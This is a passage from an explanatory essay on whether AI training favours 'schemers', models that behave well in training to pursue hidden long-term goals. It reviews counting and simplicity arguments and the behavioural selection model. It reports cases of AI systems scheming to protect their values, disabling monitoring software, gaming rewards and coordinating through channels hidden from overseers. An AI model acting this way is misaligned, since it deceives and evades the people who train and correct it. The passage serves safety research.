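In a more precise version of the argument, Hubinger divides an AI into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective for that procedure to pursue. If training is demanding enough, all three types need roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the objective. A Christ's objective has to include everything the trainers want, and a Luther's has to specify where to find that out. A Pascal's can be as simple as making teaspoons for ever. The Pascal's advantage therefore grows as the trainers' wishes get more complicated.

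Pascals are slower, because they have to work out that good behaviour serves their goals. Hubinger doubts that this will protect anyone, since favouring fast computation seems to produce worse models. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new text. He measures how strongly training favours schemers in bits, each of which doubles the odds, but he doesn't claim to know the figure. Developers might be able to correct a bias of 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, fairly easily, but they might have to redesign training if the bias were 10,000 bits.

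Hubinger also gives an argument that doesn't depend on counting. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for what its trainers want, such as going right instead of getting the coin. Later, it may understand what they want much better than those substitutes reflect. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, could gradually correct the substitutes or make the model pursue whatever it understands its trainers to want. Hubinger thinks turning the substitutes into long-term goals is easier, and would give the model its own reason to use everything it knows to score well. He expects real systems to be "a complex mess" that mixes the three types.

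### The strict and the hazy argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith carefully states the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. A non-schemer will score well only if it values those coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, as long as behaving well in training helps it achieve that goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

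Carlsmith has doubts about this argument, which he calls the strict counting argument. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still produce cars. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of possible goals, then 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

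The strict argument also assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If those are the only two cuisines, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% when every restaurant is equally likely and 50% when each cuisine is equally likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

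Carlsmith gives more weight to the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. The hazy argument is more modest than the strict one, but it still faces the problem of individuation. Carlsmith compares schemers with three other classes of model. If each class had the same weight, the probability of a schemer would be 1/4, and merging the other three would raise it to 1/2. He doesn't assign weights this way, but the hazy argument doesn't supply other weights.

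### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that we should expect networks to memorise their training data rather than learn real patterns. A network that has learned a real pattern must produce particular outputs for inputs it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training data can produce any outputs for them. There are therefore more ways to memorise the data than to learn the pattern.

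Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10 to the power of 430 million. Requiring the right answers to the 992 training problems lowers the exponent of 10 by only about 4,300. A typical assignment that meets this requirement gets only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, but the real network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

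Networks that fail in the way the parody predicts can exist without ordinary training producing them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on data held back from ordinary training. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% right on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though there were many bad ones nearby.

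Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody is a strong objection to the strict argument, but it doesn't justify a figure that low. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to worry that they would memorise, and experiments removed that worry by showing what training favours. The evidence that networks learn to add doesn't show whether training favours honest AIs over schemers, because a schemer also learns the real patterns in its training data and uses them to score well.

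### Does an AI have a slot for its goal?

Belrose and Pope also consider a way to rescue the argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could give equal probability to every goal and avoid the parody's step of giving equal probability to every pattern of behaviour. This fits a picture that Carlsmith attributes to some analyses of scheming, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and changing what is in it would redirect all the AI's abilities to the new goal. Hubinger's three-part division of an AI includes such a slot.

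Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic in this way. They defend goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. Much as in shard theory, an AI learns many context-dependent heuristics, and people may then describe the result as a goal. If this is right, there is no list of inner goals for training to select from.

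One of their arguments is that goal slots are inefficient, because an AI that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information that is useless for its actual tasks. Ruth's robot, for example, would need to know as much about gravel as about coffee. This is a good reason to doubt that narrow systems have goal slots, but it is less convincing for general assistants, because developers train them to take on a new task with every prompt. Still, an assistant's ability to take on a user's task doesn't show that it also has a separate slot for a long-term goal of its own.

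Belrose and Pope add that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that adding more plans would produce strange ones that exploit the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but would not lead the planner to blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. This shows that a system can use a score to choose plans without trying to improve the score by other means. However, the planner has a simple classifier and cannot reason about its own situation, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that can.

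Their last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether it is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would have fed its ancestors equally well. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about this, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Training likewise only has to produce AIs that behave well. But a chance to take over may be a situation that training never included. Reductionism replaces the question of what the AI's real goal is with the question of how it would behave in that situation, and Belrose and Pope agree that it is an open question which learned patterns would then prevail.

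### Counting programs

Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reply that a counting argument should count programs, which the parody doesn't do. Many programs can produce the same behaviour. If every bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each extra bit a program requires halves its probability. Simple behaviour gets more weight because it leaves more bits free to take any value.

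This changes the prediction about addition. Specifying one of 19,999 possible answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that memorises 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits for them. It can give any answers to the other problems, but specifying those takes more bits, so all the memorising programs together weigh no more than the 992 answers they share would alone. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all the memorising programs together by a factor of more than 2^13,000. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to learn to add.

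The same method applies to schemers. Byrnes imagines a list that begins "The goal is aardvark", "The goal is abacus", which is much longer than a list containing only "The goal is helpfulness". The words "The goal is", followed by random bits, are also a shorter program than one that has to specify helpfulness. In his view, counting goals and measuring simplicity are two ways of making the same argument.

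Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to name, and the machinery for scheming takes 30 more bits to specify than the machinery for pursuing a goal honestly. Suppose also that every string of bits in the goal slot names a goal that leads to scheming.

| | Cost of the goal | Extra machinery | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest program | 20 bits | None | 2⁻²⁰ |
| All schemers together | None, because any goal will do | 30 bits | 2⁻³⁰ |

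The odds favour honesty by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Dividing the schemers' goals more finely doesn't change these odds, which is an improvement on the strict argument. With four possible goals, each takes two bits to name and has a quarter of the schemers' total weight. With 1,024 goals, each takes ten bits and has 1/1,024 of the same total.

If the numbers are the other way round, with 30 bits for the intended goal and 20 for the machinery, schemers are favoured by 1,024 to 1. Nobody knows the real numbers. Byrnes would say the machinery takes few bits, because the question is about powerful AIs, which we already assume can plan ahead and deceive. The intended goal may also take few bits. A schemer has to understand what its trainers want in order to imitate a helpful AI, so an honest AI with the same understanding needs only a pointer to what they want, as a Luther has. Hubinger expects this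 pointer to be hard to get right through training.

The writer Zack Davis asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that adding up weighted possibilities is still a kind of counting, and that under any reasonable weights, most of the total falls on results people don't want. Davis replied that this argument would also rule out the image classifiers and helpful assistants that developers have successfully trained. Habryka has not calculated the weights, though he may be right about them.

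A more basic difficulty is that neural networks are not programs written in bits. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what makes a model simple and how training selects for it. For a network, the natural measure is the share of possible parameter settings that produce each kind of behaviour. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training with drawing parameters at random and keeping those that fit the data. The two methods found a given solution with similar probability, so this share may be the right quantity, but nobody can yet measure it for scheming or for honesty. Belrose and Pope point to evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. That would increase the number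 of bits needed to specify a schemer, though nobody knows by how much.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that people who count goals are picking one simplified picture of a complicated mind, and that the proportions depend on the picture. A commenter replied that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any picture. For example, very few of the parameter settings that make a huge network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author answered with an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible genomes that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendliness as reliably. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers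 actually train AI, which seems about right.

### Which motives training strengthens

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) take a different approach in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, where they consider which motives would lead an AI to behave in ways that training reinforces. Like shard theorists, they assume that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations then have more influence over what the AI does after deployment, which can have further effects, such as long-term power.

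Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible in this process:

| Motive | What the AI wants | Why training strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment | It aims at the thing that training selects for, or at something close to it |
| Scheming | Something it can get after deployment, such as long-term power | It needs to be deployed, so it tries to score well |
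| A mixture, or "kludge" | Several things, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing a grader elsewhere | Between them, its motives earn the highest reward in training |

The intended motives may earn less reward in training. If a coding test contains an error, an AI that wants to write correct code will score lower than one that wants to pass the test. Training could still produce the intended motives, because it doesn't push behaviour all the way to the best possible score. Current models often miss ways of cheating that would earn more reward, because they never try them during training.

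All three kinds of motive can earn the same reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris use other considerations to compare them. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because many long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed favours fitness-seekers instead, and may favour simple context-specific drives over both. Developers can also make the intended motives more likely by describing them clearly to the AI. Their model doesn't specify how much weight counting should get relative to these other considerations.

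Scheming has further disadvantages. A schemer may give up reward for a chance to copy itself out of the developer's control, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer must reason, in some form, that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that condition, the AI may lose it and simply seek reward.

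How developers respond to misbehaviour can again change which motivations are likely, and a count of possible goals would not show this. Developers might honestly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward now would accept if it believed them, and they would know something was wrong. An AI that wants influence after deployment would refuse so that it isn't detected, and a schemer might do the same. If developers keep retraining models until none accepts the offer, they may remove only the fitness-seekers that are easy to detect.

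Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons for and against expecting mixtures. One reason is that new kinds of task may strengthen general motives, such as fitness-seeking or scheming, much as a critic of shard theory expected varied training to favour an explicit goal. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns as well as particular texts. A commenter pointed out that larger language models also seem to memorise a larger share of their training documents word for word, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour general motives.

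On the other hand, training may not be varied enough to make general motives necessary. If developers calculate reward in only a handful of ways, one motive for each could be enough. Mixtures can also include simple rules, such as "close every bracket", that aren't about consequences. After deployment, some mixtures would lead an AI to behave much as it did in training, while others would lead it to take over if it could.

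### Scheming in some contexts

Mallen and Shlegeris think people are often too quick to assume that a schemer has the same long-term goal in every context. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemed to protect its values about animal welfare in some situations and about avoiding harm in others, and rarely schemed otherwise. This illustrates how an AI could scheme for different goals in different contexts, although the model may have cared about both sets of values all along and had reason to act on only one in each situation.

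Suppose an AI works in 20 kinds of context and has a 5% chance of having a scheming goal in each. The table compares two extreme cases. In the first, the AI's goal in each context is independent of its goals in the others. In the second, the AI has the same goal everywhere.

| Contexts with a scheming goal | Independent contexts | One goal everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 5% |
| At least two | 26% | 5% |
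| All 20 | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

The independence assumption is only illustrative. All 20 contexts share one network and much of its training, so the real figures would probably lie between the two columns. But the table shows that context-dependence can make an AI much more likely to scheme in at least one context and much less likely to scheme in all of them.

Which of these matters more depends on what a schemer needs. Mallen notes that the classical argument assumes the AI's later copies will share its goal if training leaves the relevant parts of the network unchanged. But if Ruth's robot wants teaspoons only when it is at work, it will want something else at her home, even with the same network. Behaving well in training then preserves the robot's influence over only some of its future decisions, so scheming is less worthwhile. The assumption can also fail for a robot that wants to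 hold the teaspoons itself and doesn't care whether a later copy has them.

A schemer that has its goal in only one context may also have to deal with copies of itself that don't share that goal. Developers sometimes use one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research argues that a schemer would be much safer if it reported its own attempts to take over. A context-dependent schemer might do this if being asked to monitor another copy activated a different goal. Developers can't rely on such reports, though, because the same goal might be active in both roles.

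A model that schemes in only one context can still be dangerous. For example, a coding assistant that schemes only when it works on its own monitoring software could disable that software for every other context. Agents in different contexts can also work together. According to Mallen, an OpenAI cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved many agents that coordinated for several weeks through improvised channels, even though they were in separate training and evaluation contexts. This doesn't show that the agents were schemers in the sense used here.

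### When an AI thinks about its own goals

All these arguments are attempts to predict the motives an AI has when training ends. Habryka objected that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes how this might begin. In its example, a capable assistant finishes sorting product reviews and asks itself why it was doing that. Sorting them was a step towards evaluating the product, as the user had asked. The assistant might stop there, or go on to ask why it follows the user's goals at all.

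An AI may question its goals without changing them. A commenter on the post compared this to thirst. People can ask why they get thirsty and whether they want to, but they can't decide to stop. Similarly, an AI may conclude that one of its motives is arbitrary and still have it. But if it can influence its later training or the notes its copies read, it may have more power over its motives than people have over thirst.

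Reflection could make an AI with mixed motives safer or more dangerous. An AI that schemes only in some situations might notice this in others and report it. It might instead try to reconcile its motives and end up with one long-term goal that it pursues everywhere. Mallen now thinks that consistent, hostile misalignment in the near future would most plausibly arise in an AI that starts deployment with largely benign motives and develops dangerous ones later. Such an AI would not have been a schemer during training, so even a correct count of the schemers that training can produce would not include it.
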